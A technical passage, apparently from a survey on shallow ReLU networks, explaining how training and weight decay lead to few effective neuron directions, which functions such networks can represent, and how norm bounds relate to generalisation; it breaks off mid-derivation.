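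In the fixed-data limit, by contrast, a large share of the network lines up along each direction. In the one-point example, 91% of the neurons were active on the data point at a temperature of 10⁻³. The weight decay penalty is the same for both arrangements, because splitting a neuron into copies doesn't change it. The choice between them therefore depends on the entropy, and the balance is different when each neuron has hundreds of input weights. Both arrangements have few distinct directions, but they don't both have few non-zero neurons.

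Sparsity also depends on the type of neuron. Of the networks van Meegen and Sompolinsky studied, only those with ReLUs relied on a few individual neurons for the task. With a smooth step function instead of the ReLU, large groups of neurons responded to the same combinations of classes. In linear networks, every neuron responded to all classes with different strengths.

The same sparse pattern appeared when van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained without noise. They attribute it mainly to weight decay, which in their setting becomes stronger on the output weights as the data set grows. This scaling is uncommon, and they suggest that this is why earlier experiments had not shown the pattern.

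## Can sparsity arise without weight decay?

Liang and colleagues used weight decay in the 1,000-neuron experiment of the previous section, but they also started from very small weights, and either could have lined up the neurons. Without weight decay, every network that fits the data has the same loss, whether it uses three directions or a thousand, so any preference for few directions has to come from the path that training takes.

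### How tiny neurons line up

Write v = (w, b) for a neuron's input weights and bias. Without weight decay, gradient descent with small steps moves the neuron according to

da/dt = v·D and dv/dt = a·D, where D = (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))·x̃ⱼ

and the sum runs over the data points on which the neuron is active. Both a² and |v|² change at the rate 2a·(v·D), so their difference stays constant. A neuron that starts balanced, with |a| = |v|, therefore stays balanced, and its output weight never changes sign.

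If all starting weights are tiny, f is nearly zero at first, so D depends only on the labels and on the neuron's cell. Inside a cell, D is then fixed and v moves parallel to it, so the part of v perpendicular to D keeps its starting length while the part along D grows. Take a neuron with a > 0 whose v starts with length 10⁻⁶, at 60° to D. By the time its length is 10⁻³, the angle is 0.05°. The product |a|·|v| is only 10⁻⁶, so the loss has hardly changed. Growing from size ε to size one takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/|D|, so a smaller start gives the neurons longer to align with D.

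On its way a neuron can cross several cells. If a > 0, its direction u moves uphill on the function

G(u) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ·max(0, u·x̃ⱼ),

and if a < 0 it moves downhill. G is λ times the certificate η of a network whose output is zero. Like η, it therefore has at most one peak or trough inside a cell, at D/|D| or −D/|D|. Peaks for positive neurons can also lie on a boundary, with the kink exactly at a data point whose label is negative.

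Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this mechanism in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) and called the peaks and troughs extremal vectors. They proved that as the starting weights and the step size go to zero, the trained function approaches one of a finite list of functions, which depends on the data but not on the width. For n points on a line, each function on the list has at most 2n + 1 kinks.

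Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, showed that the starting weights only have to be below a threshold that again depends on the data and not on the width, so their theorem also holds for infinitely wide networks. It assumes that |a| ≥ |v| at the start and that G has no saddle points. Neurons that start almost opposite to D don't line up because they turn arbitrarily slowly, and neurons that are inactive on every data point don't line up because they never move. Without weight decay, the inactive neurons keep their original directions and tiny weights, so the effective width is small only if the count ignores neurons that have stayed near their starting size.

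Researchers often call this clustering of directions condensation. In one of the first experiments, Maennel and colleagues trained 200 neurons on the points x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. They drew the starting weights once and multiplied them by various factors. The pieces of the learned function looked straight only for factors of 0.1 and below, and the function then usually joined the five points. The kinks first moved towards data points while the loss stayed nearly constant, and then the loss fell.

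When Maennel and colleagues instead sampled the data from a function with five straight pieces, the kinks gathered at that function's bends, however many points they sampled. They also tried MNIST, adding one neuron at a time to imitate training from a vanishingly small initialization. This procedure needed very few neurons to fit the training images. It matched the test accuracy of ordinary training when there were many images but did worse when there were few. They suspect that ordinary training of a wide network produces something like an ensemble of these small networks, which would use more directions than a single small network does.

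### The whole course of training for orthogonal inputs

Neurons align while the output is still zero, and they can turn again as they grow. In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) followed training to the end in a case where the neurons do not turn again, assuming that the vectors x̃ⱼ are orthonormal.

For a positive neuron that is active on data point k, the value v·x̃ₖ then changes at the rate a·yₖ/n. This value grows if the label is positive, but if the label is negative it falls to zero and the neuron switches off on that point. The neuron therefore ends up active on exactly the positive-label points where it started active. Each non-empty set of such points gives a different direction, so twenty positive labels allow more than a million directions.

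Only one of these directions ends up mattering. A neuron's growth rate is |D|, which is largest when the neuron is active on all the positive-label points. Such neurons fit all the positive labels first, and this removes the errors that made the other positive neurons grow. Negative neurons fit the negative labels in the same way, at their own speed. Between the two phases the loss stays on a plateau, because the weights are close to a saddle point. In the limit of small starting weights the network ends as

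f(x) = max(0, s₊·x̃) − max(0, s₋·x̃),

where s₊ is the sum of yⱼ·x̃ⱼ over the positive labels and s₋ is the sum of |yⱼ|·x̃ⱼ over the negative ones.

A dual certificate confirms that this two-neuron network is a minimum-norm interpolator. Let pⱼ be yⱼ/|s₊| for positive labels and yⱼ/|s₋| for negative ones. The positive pⱼ form a vector of length one, and the outputs of a unit-length neuron on orthonormal points form a vector of length at most one, so η never exceeds 1. The same argument with the negative pⱼ shows that η never falls below −1. The sum Σ pⱼ·yⱼ equals |s₊| + |s₋|, which is the network's total variation.

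Boursier and colleagues tested the theory on a line, where two points can be orthogonal once each is given an extra coordinate of 1. The points were x = −0.5 with label −1 and x = 2 with label 1. They trained 60 neurons from an initialization scale of 10⁻⁶/√60 with a step size of 0.001. The loss left its first plateau after about 5,000 steps and its second after about 11,000. This fits the theory, in which D is twice as long for the positive label as for the negative one. The predicted function has a kink at each point, with slope 0.8 between them and 0.4 on either side. Its total variation is 1.34. A straight line everywhere would also fit the points, but its total variation would be at least 1.6.

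The proof requires a positive neuron that starts active on all the positive-label points and a negative neuron that starts active on all the negative-label points. With 20 positive labels, about one random neuron in a million meets the first condition, so the width has to grow exponentially with n. With fewer neurons, Boursier and colleagues expect the loss to still reach zero, but with a function that has more than two kinks and a larger norm than necessary.

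The starting weights must be exponentially small as well. With 50 equal positive labels, a neuron active on all but one of those examples grows at 99% of the rate of a neuron active on all of them. If both start at size 10⁻⁶, the slower neuron reaches about 0.87 by the time the faster one reaches 1. To keep the slower neuron below 0.1, both would have to start at about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This calculation overstates the problem in practice, since Boursier and colleagues found that training from larger weights also seemed to approach the minimum-norm interpolator, though without the second plateau.

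The preference for a small norm may also be specific to the ReLU. Boursier and colleagues cite a result by Lyu and colleagues (2021) that training with leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope on their inactive side, may not lead to the smallest norm.

### When early alignment leads to a poor fit

Fewer directions are not always better. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a family of three-point data sets on which a network of any width, started from small weights, ends up equivalent to a single neuron and never fits the data. The points x = −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1 are an example. Two neurons can fit them exactly:

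f(x) = max(0, 0.05 + 1.056·x) + max(0, 0.05 − 1.056·x).

The vectors x̃ⱼ are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), and any two of them have a positive inner product. Since all labels are also positive, D has a positive inner product with all three vectors in every cell where the neuron is active on at least one point. Every active positive neuron therefore turns until it is active on all three points and lines up along (0, 1), the constant neuron, while negative neurons shrink.

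From then on the positive neurons act as one neuron that is linear on the data, so the network converges to the least-squares line, which here is the constant 0.7. The remaining errors yⱼ − f(xⱼ) are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A positive neuron active only at x = 0.9 would grow and reduce the loss, but no such neuron exists, because every positive neuron is active on all three points or on none. Negative neurons never grow, because the ReLU is convex and the sum of any neuron's outputs weighted by these errors is therefore at least zero. Training stops at a loss of 0.09.

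The result holds at infinite width but doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem that a converging flow ends at a global minimum, because that theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU weights. Their flow can open a gap in the set of directions the neurons cover, since a neuron that is inactive on all the data stays where it is while a neighbour just across the cell boundary moves away at a finite speed.

The network can fit these three points if some neurons begin with |a| < |v|, because their output weights can change sign during alignment and enough directions remain. A leaky ReLU network also fits them, because no neuron is ever completely inactive. But Boursier and Flammarion report another data set on which fitting took eight neurons and the trained network was equivalent to only five. Initializing with |a| < |v| failed there too.

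Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that a vanishingly small initialization leaves a single neuron when all labels are positive and the inputs lie in the unit ball. They considered this limit too strict to describe practice. With an ordinary small initialization, some small neurons remain in every cell and can grow later, when the errors have changed.

A larger data set can reduce the number of directions further. G is an average over the data points, so as n grows it approaches a fixed function, and its peaks and troughs settle near those of that function. If the labels are a linear function of x plus random noise, the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, and the network has no bias, the fixed function has one peak and one trough in opposite directions. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* proves that training then ends with two nearly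 opposite neurons, whatever the width, once n exceeds a constant times d³·log d. Each neuron is the least-squares fit to its half of the data. By contrast, the bound on the number of directions in an optimal network grows with n.

The theorem requires that no input lies close to the boundary between the two halves. The paper's experiment dropped this requirement and used 10,000 neurons, five Gaussian inputs and starting weights with a variance of 10⁻⁵/m. The network fitted the training data perfectly only up to about 3,000 points. With 5,000 points, 91% of the neurons lay within 26° of the least-squares direction or its opposite, compared with 31% for 500 points. These shares do not give an effective width, because 26° is a much looser criterion than the 0.045° clusters of the previous section. Some neurons also stayed unaligned and later grew to fit individual data points, with little effect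 on the rest of the function.

Liang and colleagues point out that nearly all proofs that training alone aligns the neurons assume special data, such as orthogonal inputs, labels from a single neuron, or the three points above. For general data, the list of functions given by Maennel and colleagues is finite but can be very long.

### Large starting weights

With large starting weights and a squared error, the network stays in the lazy regime. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that gradient descent on the network's linear approximation converges to the global minimum closest to the starting weights.

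A simplified case shows what this does to the function. Take inputs on a line and neurons max(0, x − t) with kinks spread evenly over an interval that contains the data. Train only their output weights c(t), starting from zero. The network is

f(x) = ∫ c(t)·max(0, x − t) dt,

and the solution closest to the start has the smallest ∫c(t)² dt among all those that fit the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

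c(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ·max(0, xⱼ − t)

for some numbers pⱼ. This is the function h(t) from the section on penalised biases. There, an optimal network could have kinks only where |h| reached its bound. Here h is itself the output weight, so almost every neuron to the left of the last data point has a non-zero weight. Since f″(t) = c(t) is continuous and straight between neighbouring data points, f is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The effective width is close to the full width.

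Boursier and Flammarion conclude that an intermediate starting scale may be the best compromise in practice, since small initial weights can lead to a poor fit and large ones prevent feature learning. With squared error, the starting scale has a permanent effect because training stops when the errors vanish, whatever values the weights have reached.

### Logistic loss and the largest margin

In classification with labels 1 and −1, training does not stop in this way. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) is always positive, so once the network classifies every point correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the loss. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that for linear models, the weights grow forever and only their direction converges.

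The points that the network classifies least confidently determine the direction. If y·f(x) is 10 at one point and 20 at another, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that a linear classifier therefore converges in direction to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of yⱼ·f(xⱼ) when the weights have length one. The direction converges very slowly, at a rate only logarithmic in that of the loss.

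For a shallow ReLU network, the corresponding problem is to maximise the margin, the smallest yⱼ·f(xⱼ), over all measures μ with ‖μ‖ = 1. Up to scaling, this is equivalent to minimising ‖μ‖ subject to yⱼ·f(xⱼ) ≥ 1, the classification problem that Drabik and colleagues solved on a line. By the merging argument, any network with the largest margin has finitely many directions.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that infinitely wide networks reach this largest margin under the following conditions:

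- The loss falls exponentially for points far on the correct side, as the logistic loss does.
- The starting neurons cover every direction.
- Each neuron's output is a smooth function of its weights, multiplying these by c > 0 multiplies the output by c², and some network can fit any labels on the training inputs.
- The distribution of neurons over directions converges, and so do the shares of the data points in the gradient. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave its proof open.

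The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU but allows its square, max(0, z)². For the ReLU itself, Chizat and Bach have a partial result that replaces the finite data set with a continuous distribution of inputs and assumes a stronger form of convergence. The merging argument fails in both cases, because a squared ReLU is not linear inside a cell and a continuous distribution creates infinitely many cells.

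A weaker result by Lyu and Li, extended by Ji and Telgarsky, covers finite ReLU networks and finite data. Once the loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of the margin problem but need not be optimal. For a neuron inside a cell, these conditions give v = a·z, where z is a weighted sum of yⱼ·x̃ⱼ over the active data points with the smallest margin. All neurons in the cell share z, so they line up, as they do at stationary points of gradient descent with weight decay. Neurons that are inactive on all data stay the same size while the others grow without limit, so they become negligible by comparison.

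Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, used this result to bound the number of straight pieces in the trained function when the input is one-dimensional. They took labels from the sign of a teacher network with r neurons and proved that, with high probability, the trained network converges in direction to a function with at most 32r + 67 pieces. For r = 5 that is 227 pieces, however many data points or neurons there are. The theorem does not bound the number of neuron directions, which can be large even when the function has few pieces, as the ring of neurons in an earlier section showed. It therefore does not establish an effective width of order r, although people often describe it that way.

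The hidden weights must start large, with a standard deviation that grows like n². This keeps the kinks almost still until the network classifies all points correctly. The required width depends on the shortest interval over which the labels keep the same sign, not on n. For example, the theorem's bound is about 240,000 neurons if this interval has length 0.2, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, r is 5 and the allowed failure probability is 10%. At least 1.3r neurons are necessary.

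An experiment by Chizat and Bach also suggests that large initial weights matter less with logistic loss. They trained a ReLU network of 1,000 neurons on points in the plane, with initial weights of standard deviation 40. The classifier first approached the largest-margin solution of the lazy regime, and much later the one for the variation norm. In other runs, the boundary between the classes consisted of straight segments when they trained both layers and was smooth when they trained only the output weights.

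Nobody has a convergence rate for the full infinite-width dynamics, so a practical run may well end during the lazy phase. According to Liang and colleagues, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) showed that a ReLU network trained on infinitely many samples from Gaussian clusters separates the classes with a straight boundary.

### Noise in the labels

With squared error, random noise can keep the weights moving after the network has fitted the data. This happens, for example, when each step of gradient descent uses one random data point and adds a fresh random number to its label. Blanc, Gupta, Valiant and Valiant studied this method in 2019, and de Dios and Bruna build on their theorem. After a long time, the weights concentrate near values that fit the data and locally minimise the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Roughly, the noise shakes the weights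 by a similar amount everywhere. This changes the output more where the gradient is long, which raises the average loss there, so the weights drift towards shorter gradients.

For a single neuron a·max(0, v·x̃), the derivative with respect to a is max(0, v·x̃). The derivative with respect to v is a·x̃ where the neuron is active and zero elsewhere. The average squared length of the gradient is therefore

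R² + a²·Q,

where R is the root mean square of the neuron's activation max(0, v·x̃ⱼ) over the n data points, and Q is 1/n times the sum of |x̃ⱼ|² over the active ones. Multiplying v by c and dividing a by c turns this into c²R² + a²Q/c². Its minimum over c is

2·|a|·R·√Q.

Training with label noise thus adds a hidden penalty similar to the weight decay penalty |a|·|v|, but based on a neuron's activations on the data. De Dios and Bruna write it as |a|·R, omitting a factor √Q that is the same for all neurons in a cell and so does not affect merging. By the triangle inequality, the merged neuron's R is at most the sum of the original neurons' R values, and it is strictly smaller unless their activations on the data are proportional.

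But √Q differs between cells, so it can change which network has the smallest penalty. The four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) from the section on penalised biases are an example:

| Fit | Weight decay | \|a\|·R | \|a\|·R·√Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·max(0, x − 1.5) | 3.606 | 1.581 | 3.062 |
| max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) | 3.650 | 1.618 | 2.956 |

The full penalty has a lower value for the fit with two kinks. De Dios and Bruna describe the hidden penalty as independent of where the data lie relative to zero. This is true of R but not of Q, which contains |x|².

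The fit with two kinks also shows when sparsity fails. Its second neuron is active at only one data point, x = 3. Any neuron c·max(0, x − t) with t between 2 and 3 that outputs 1 at x = 3 has the same activation and the same penalty, and so does any mixture of such neurons. Minimizing the penalty can therefore give one kink or infinitely many.

De Dios and Bruna therefore require every neuron to be in what they call the bulk of the data, where its activations determine its v. For points in general position, each neuron must be active on at least d + 1 of them. Under this condition, the merging argument shows that a network with the smallest hidden penalty has finitely many directions, however wide it is. The condition is unnecessary with weight decay because |v| distinguishes between neurons even when their activations are the same.

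This result does not fully describe training, because the finite count applies to global minimisers, while the theorem of Blanc and colleagues shows only that training reaches local minimisers of the hidden penalty. The time this takes depends on the size of the noise and the number of weights.

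## Which functions can these networks represent?

On a finite data set, every network that minimises the loss with weight decay on all weights is a finite sum of neurons, so it computes a piecewise linear function. But a larger data set can require more neurons, and a sequence of such networks can approach a curved function like x²/2. The general question is therefore which functions these networks can approach as the numbers of data points and neurons grow.

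Shallow networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we want if their weights can be arbitrarily large, a classical theorem that E and Wojtowytsch (2020) recall in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions*. But the total output weight may have to grow without limit as the error shrinks. If the total stays below a number V for a sequence of networks, the function they converge to has a variation norm of at most V, because the measures of such networks always have a convergent subsequence. Conversely, finite networks of total output weight V can approximate every function with variation norm V as closely as we want, as we prove next.

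### Approximation by random sampling

Let f have variation norm V, and let all inputs satisfy |x̃| ≤ R. Some measure μ of total variation V represents f. Draw m directions u₁, …, uₘ independently, with probability proportional to the weight that μ has there, and let sᵢ be the sign of μ at uᵢ. The sampled network is

g(x) = (V/m) Σᵢ sᵢ·max(0, uᵢ·x̃).

At any input x, the random number V·sᵢ·max(0, uᵢ·x̃) has mean f(x) and size at most V·R. The average of m independent copies therefore has a variance of at most V²R²/m. This bound holds at every x, so it also holds for the squared error averaged over the inputs. At least one draw does no worse than the average draw, so some network with m neurons has a root mean square error of at most

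V·R/√m.

Its total output weight is V, the same as for f. According to Siegel and Xu's *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (2021), the argument goes back to Maurey, and Barron first used it for neural networks. Baturin's bound on the penalised loss, from an earlier section, uses the same kind of draw.

The input dimension d affects this bound only through V and R. For general continuous functions, E and Wojtowytsch note that the number of neurons needed for an error ε grows like ε⁻ᵈ. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is on the order of ten billion neurons, compared with 100·V²R² for a function of variation norm V.

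### Faster rates for ReLU

Random sampling uses more neurons than necessary. The function x²/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 is the average of max(0, x − t) over all t in the interval. If we approximate it by averaging over 100 random values of t, the root mean square error is typically about 0.018. If we space the values evenly, the error is 0.0000056.

Even spacing helps because neurons with similar directions compute similar functions. In higher dimensions we can divide the sphere of directions into about m patches and sample within each one. The error then depends only on how much the neurons in a patch differ. Siegel and Xu improve on this by first approximating each neuron with a fixed combination of a few neurons from its patch, much as a polynomial interpolates a smooth function, and then sampling only the remaining difference.

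The size of the remainder depends on how smoothly a neuron changes with its direction. The derivative of max(0, u·x̃) with respect to u is x̃ where the neuron is active and zero elsewhere. If the boundary moves by a small distance δ, this derivative changes only on a strip of width about δ, which is a root mean square change of order √δ. A ReLU neuron therefore has one and a half derivatives in this sense, and the error falls like

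m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

Bach had already obtained this exponent, even for the largest error over all inputs. He used Matoušek's theorem on approximating zonoids, which are convex bodies that are limits of sums of line segments. Each neuron corresponds to one segment. Siegel and Xu proved that no better exponent is possible for the root mean square error if the output weights stay bounded.

Less was known for other ways of measuring the error, which *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lists as an open problem. Siegel returned to the largest error in a 2023 paper on the optimal approximation of zonoids, which *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) cites.

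The gain over 1/√m disappears as d grows. The faster rate also has constants that depend on d, and Siegel and Xu say these may be quite large, so the simple sampling bound can be the better guarantee for moderate m in high dimensions.

### Comparison with a fixed list of functions

A kernel method combines functions that are fixed before the data is used. Siegel and Xu calculated that, even with the best possible m functions, the worst-case error over functions of variation norm one falls only like m^(−3/(2d)). The table gives the factor by which m has to grow to halve the error, ignoring constants.

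| Input dimension d | Neurons with free directions | Best fixed list of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 10²⁰ |

The lower bound applies to the lazy regime, where a network of width m amounts to a combination of at most m·(d + 2) fixed functions, one per weight.

Bach's comparison of two norms explains where the difference comes from. Let τ be the uniform distribution over directions, and write f with a density p:

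f(x) = ∫ p(u)·max(0, u·x̃) dτ(u).

The variation norm is the smallest value that ∫|p| dτ can reach or approach. The kernel norm is the smallest value of √(∫p² dτ) and corresponds to the squared penalty with fixed directions from the first section. The kernel norm is never smaller than the variation norm, so the kernel space lies inside the variation space.

A single neuron of unit length, with direction u, has a variation norm of at most one, because one atom of weight 1 represents it. To approximate it with a density p, we can spread the weight evenly over all directions within some angle of u. If these directions make up a fraction q of the sphere, the density there is 1/q. ∫|p| dτ is 1 whatever the angle, but the square root of ∫p² dτ is 1/√q. For an angle of 10°, this square root is 4.2 when d = 1 and about 18,000 when d = 10, and it grows without limit as the angle shrinks to zero.

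If f has a density p, its gradient at x is the integral of p(u)·w over the directions that are active at x. When x moves a little, the set of active directions changes only by a thin wedge, so the integral changes only a little. Every function with a density therefore has a continuous gradient. A neuron's gradient jumps at its kink, so a neuron lies outside the kernel space.

This argument assumes that only the output weights are trained. In the full lazy regime, the input weights also move slightly, which adds the neurons' derivatives with respect to u to the fixed list of functions. These derivatives jump at the neuron's boundary, so the space is larger and the argument about kinks does not carry over directly. The lower bound in the table still applies.

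For functions in Bach's kernel space, learning the neurons' directions does not improve the exponent. Bach shows that m suitably sampled fixed neurons approximate a function of kernel norm one with a root mean square error of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), the same rate as above. The advantage of letting the neurons move is that many more functions then have a small norm.

### Functions of a few directions

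Suppose a function of 1,000 inputs depends only on one linear combination of them, so f(x) = φ(w·x) with |w| = 1. We can represent φ with a one-input network, then replace each neuron max(0, c·t + b) with max(0, c·(w·x) + b) to represent f. The new weight vector cw has the same length as c, so the total variation stays the same. The variation norm of f is therefore no larger than that of φ, for any number of inputs.

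The weight of this measure sits on a circle of directions, those whose input weights are parallel to w. In the kernel space this is impossible for d ≥ 2 because a circle has zero area on the sphere, so a density has to spread weight over directions that have nothing to do with f. Bach gives two consequences:

- A linear function with unit slope on the unit sphere has a variation norm of at most 2 in any dimension, but a kernel norm that grows like √d.
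- Some functions of a single projection with about d/2 bounded derivatives still lie outside the kernel space.

The same holds for functions of s directions. If f is only known to be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, it may not have a finite variation norm, but functions of larger and larger norm can approach it. Halving the error multiplies Bach's bound on the required norm by about 2^((s+1)/2), up to logarithms. This factor is 2.8 for s = 2 and more than 10¹⁵ for a Lipschitz function that depends on all of its 100 inputs.

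The variation space does not remove the difficulty of high dimensions in general. In Bach's results, a function of all d inputs is guaranteed to have a finite norm only if it has about (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives, which means 52 derivatives for 100 inputs. The networks have an advantage when the function depends on only a few directions in the input, even if those directions are not known in advance. The next section covers whether the networks can learn such functions from few data points.

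### Where kinks can be

Functions with finite variation norm can have kinks, but only of a restricted kind. Move through a point x in direction v, and let the slope change at x be the slope just after x minus the slope just before it. A neuron whose boundary misses x contributes nothing. A neuron whose boundary passes through x contributes |w·v| times its output weight. The slope change of the whole network is therefore

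∫ |w·v| dμ(u), over all directions u with u·x̃ = 0.

A line L in the plane meets any other line in at most one point. Since the total weight is finite, only countably many points of L can have a positive amount of weight from other neurons' boundaries passing through them. At all remaining points, the slope change across L comes from neurons whose boundary is exactly L, and these contribute the same amount everywhere along it. A kink along L therefore cannot stop partway. An earlier section used this rule to show that finite networks cannot represent max(0, u, v). By the formula, that function has an infinite variation norm, so infinitely wide networks with finite total weight cannot represent it either.

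In a related result, Ongie and colleagues used the Fourier transform to show that nearly all piecewise linear functions that are zero outside a bounded region have an infinite norm, even with free biases and a free linear term. An example is the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), whose kinks along the axes end at its edge. A network with two hidden layers represents it exactly with five neurons: four in the first layer to compute |x₁| and |x₂|, and one in the second to combine them.

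They also conjectured that a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces has a finite norm only if a finite shallow network represents it. The formula for the slope change proves this. It implies that each kink has the same size along its whole line, so subtracting one neuron for each of the finitely many lines leaves a function with no kinks, which must be linear. The same argument works for planes and hyperplanes, where the exceptional points have zero area. Infinite width therefore adds no new piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces.

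Kinks along curves are impossible too. Consider the distance from the unit circle in the plane, f(x) = | |x| − 1 |. At each point of the circle, the slope in the outward direction v changes from −1 to 1. Since |w·v| is at most 1, the neurons whose kink lines pass through that point must have a total weight of at least 2. Any line meets the circle in at most two points, so N points on the circle require a total weight of at least N. This holds for every N, so f has infinite norm.

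E and Wojtowytsch prove more generally that the kinks of a function with finite norm lie in a countable union of flat pieces, such as points, lines and planes. The distance from any curved surface therefore has infinite norm. They also show that linear maps and shifts are the only smooth changes of coordinates that always keep the norm finite. For example, bending the boundary of the neuron max(0, x₂) into a parabola gives max(0, x₂ − x₁²), which has infinite norm.

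These networks can represent |x|, the distance from the origin. In the plane, |x| equals half the integral of max(0, x·e) over all unit vectors e, so its variation norm is at most π. The boundary of every neuron in this integral passes through the origin, the only point where |x| has a kink.

### Expensive functions

A network can still approximate the distance from the circle, but its total weight must grow as the error shrinks. To estimate how much, we can replace the slope change with the second difference f(x + hv) + f(x − hv) − 2f(x), where h is a small step. For this function, the second difference is 2h at every point of the circle. Only neurons with boundaries within about h of a point contribute there, and a single boundary can be that close to only a small part of the circle. A network whose largest error is ε therefore needs a total weight of at least about 0.8/√ε for small ε,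 or about 80 for an error of 0.0001.

Smooth functions that vanish outside a bounded region can have a finite norm. In three dimensions, the bump (1 − |x|²)², set to zero outside the unit ball, has a norm of about 46 in the setting of Ongie and colleagues. Squeezing a bump into a ball of radius r without changing its height divides the norm by r, so the same bump with radius 0.01 has a norm of about 4,600. Ongie and colleagues point out that this growth is useful, since otherwise the fit to the data with the smallest norm could be a row of spikes.

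The bump also has to be smoother in higher dimensions. For odd d of at least 3, the function (1 − |x|²)ᵏ has a finite norm only if k is at least (d + 1)/2, so the bump with k = 2 has an infinite norm in five dimensions. The infinitely differentiable bump exp(−1/(1 − |x|²)) has a finite norm in all odd dimensions.

These norms are defined for functions on all of space. A network only has to match a function on the region the data cover, and *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) develops the theory for bounded regions. On such a region the norm can be much smaller. If all inputs have positive coordinates, for example, the pyramid equals the single neuron max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

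### Does sparsity cost expressive power?

Fixing the number of neurons would limit which functions the networks can approximate. Le and colleagues show that the functions computed by shallow ReLU networks of a given size on a cube form a closed set. Networks of that size can therefore approximate a function arbitrarily closely only if one of them computes it exactly. For example, a network with three neurons can approximate x²/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 with at most four straight pieces. At least one piece has length ¼ or more, and the best straight line on a piece of length ℓ has a maximum error of ℓ²/16. The network's maximum error is therefore at least 1/256, however we train it.

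Weight decay does not impose such a limit on the number of neurons, because the bound of Del Grande and colleagues on that number grows as data are added. Using finitely many neurons also doesn't worsen the optimum on a given data set, because n neurons are always enough to reach it.

The penalty does restrict the norm. An optimal network cannot have a higher loss than the network that outputs zero, so

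λ‖μ‖ ≤ (1/2n) Σⱼ yⱼ².

With λ = 0.01 and labels between −1 and 1, the total variation is at most 50. By the estimate above, the network's largest error in approximating the distance from the unit circle is then at least about 0.00025, regardless of its width or the number of data points. A smaller λ allows a larger total variation and a smaller error.

An optimal network can also have more neurons than it takes to approximate the function closely. To fit the labels x²/2 exactly at 1,000 points between 0 and 1, a network needs at least 499 neurons, as an earlier section showed. A network with 100 evenly spaced kinks approximates x²/2 on this interval to within 0.0000125.

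## Does a small effective width explain good generalisation?

A small effective width can explain good generalisation if it stays small as the data set grows. A model generalises when it does about as well on new data as on the training data, and it usually does so when it has far fewer parameters than data points. A trained network of a million neurons may compute the same function as one with ten, which has only 110 free parameters if there are ten inputs. But the theorems of the earlier sections don't guarantee that the effective width stays small as the data set grows, and they also apply to labels that contain no pattern to learn.

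### Counting neurons on random labels

If the labels were coin flips, a network that fit them exactly would have learned nothing useful for predicting new ones. An optimal network with at most n neurons would still exist, because the argument that removes surplus neurons works for any labels. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, give a smaller bound, n − (d + 1), for networks with free biases and a free linear term. It also holds for any labels, so neither bound by itself explains good generalisation.

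The bounds on the effective width of every optimal network depend only on the inputs and grow with n. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar give this growth as one reason why their own bound is insufficient for generalisation.

The number of neurons used can be a poor guide to generalisation, as two data sets with the same inputs show. The inputs are 1,000 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and the network has free biases and a free linear term.

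| Labels | Neurons needed for an exact fit | Smallest total change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | at least 499 | just under 1 |
| random, 1 or −1 | at most 998 | about 2,000,000 |

The random labels need at most twice as many neurons as the parabola, but the total change of slope is two million times larger.

In regression, even a small and fixed number of neurons does not guarantee good generalisation. Three neurons can form a tent of height 10⁶ over an interval of length 10⁻⁶. Adding this tent to any network trained on 1,000 random inputs between 0 and 1 almost certainly leaves the training error unchanged, because the chance that any of the inputs lies under the tent is only 0.1%. But it raises the mean squared error on new data by about 330,000. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar make the same point more generally, noting that piecewise linear functions with a limited number of pieces are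 still a very large class.

### Why a small norm does limit the error

The tent's slope changes by a total of 8·10¹², so a limit on the variation norm rules it out. Such a limit also gives a bound on the error that does not depend on the width. The proof relies on measuring how well networks of limited norm can fit labels chosen by coin flips.

Let all inputs satisfy |x̃| ≤ R, and consider all networks with a variation norm of at most V. For n coin flips sⱼ = ±1, define the match of a network f as (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ·f(xⱼ). It is 1 if f reproduces all the flips and near 0 if f is unrelated to them. Writing f as an integral over directions gives

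(1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ·f(xⱼ) = ∫ g(u) dμ(u), where g(u) = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ·max(0, u·x̃ⱼ).

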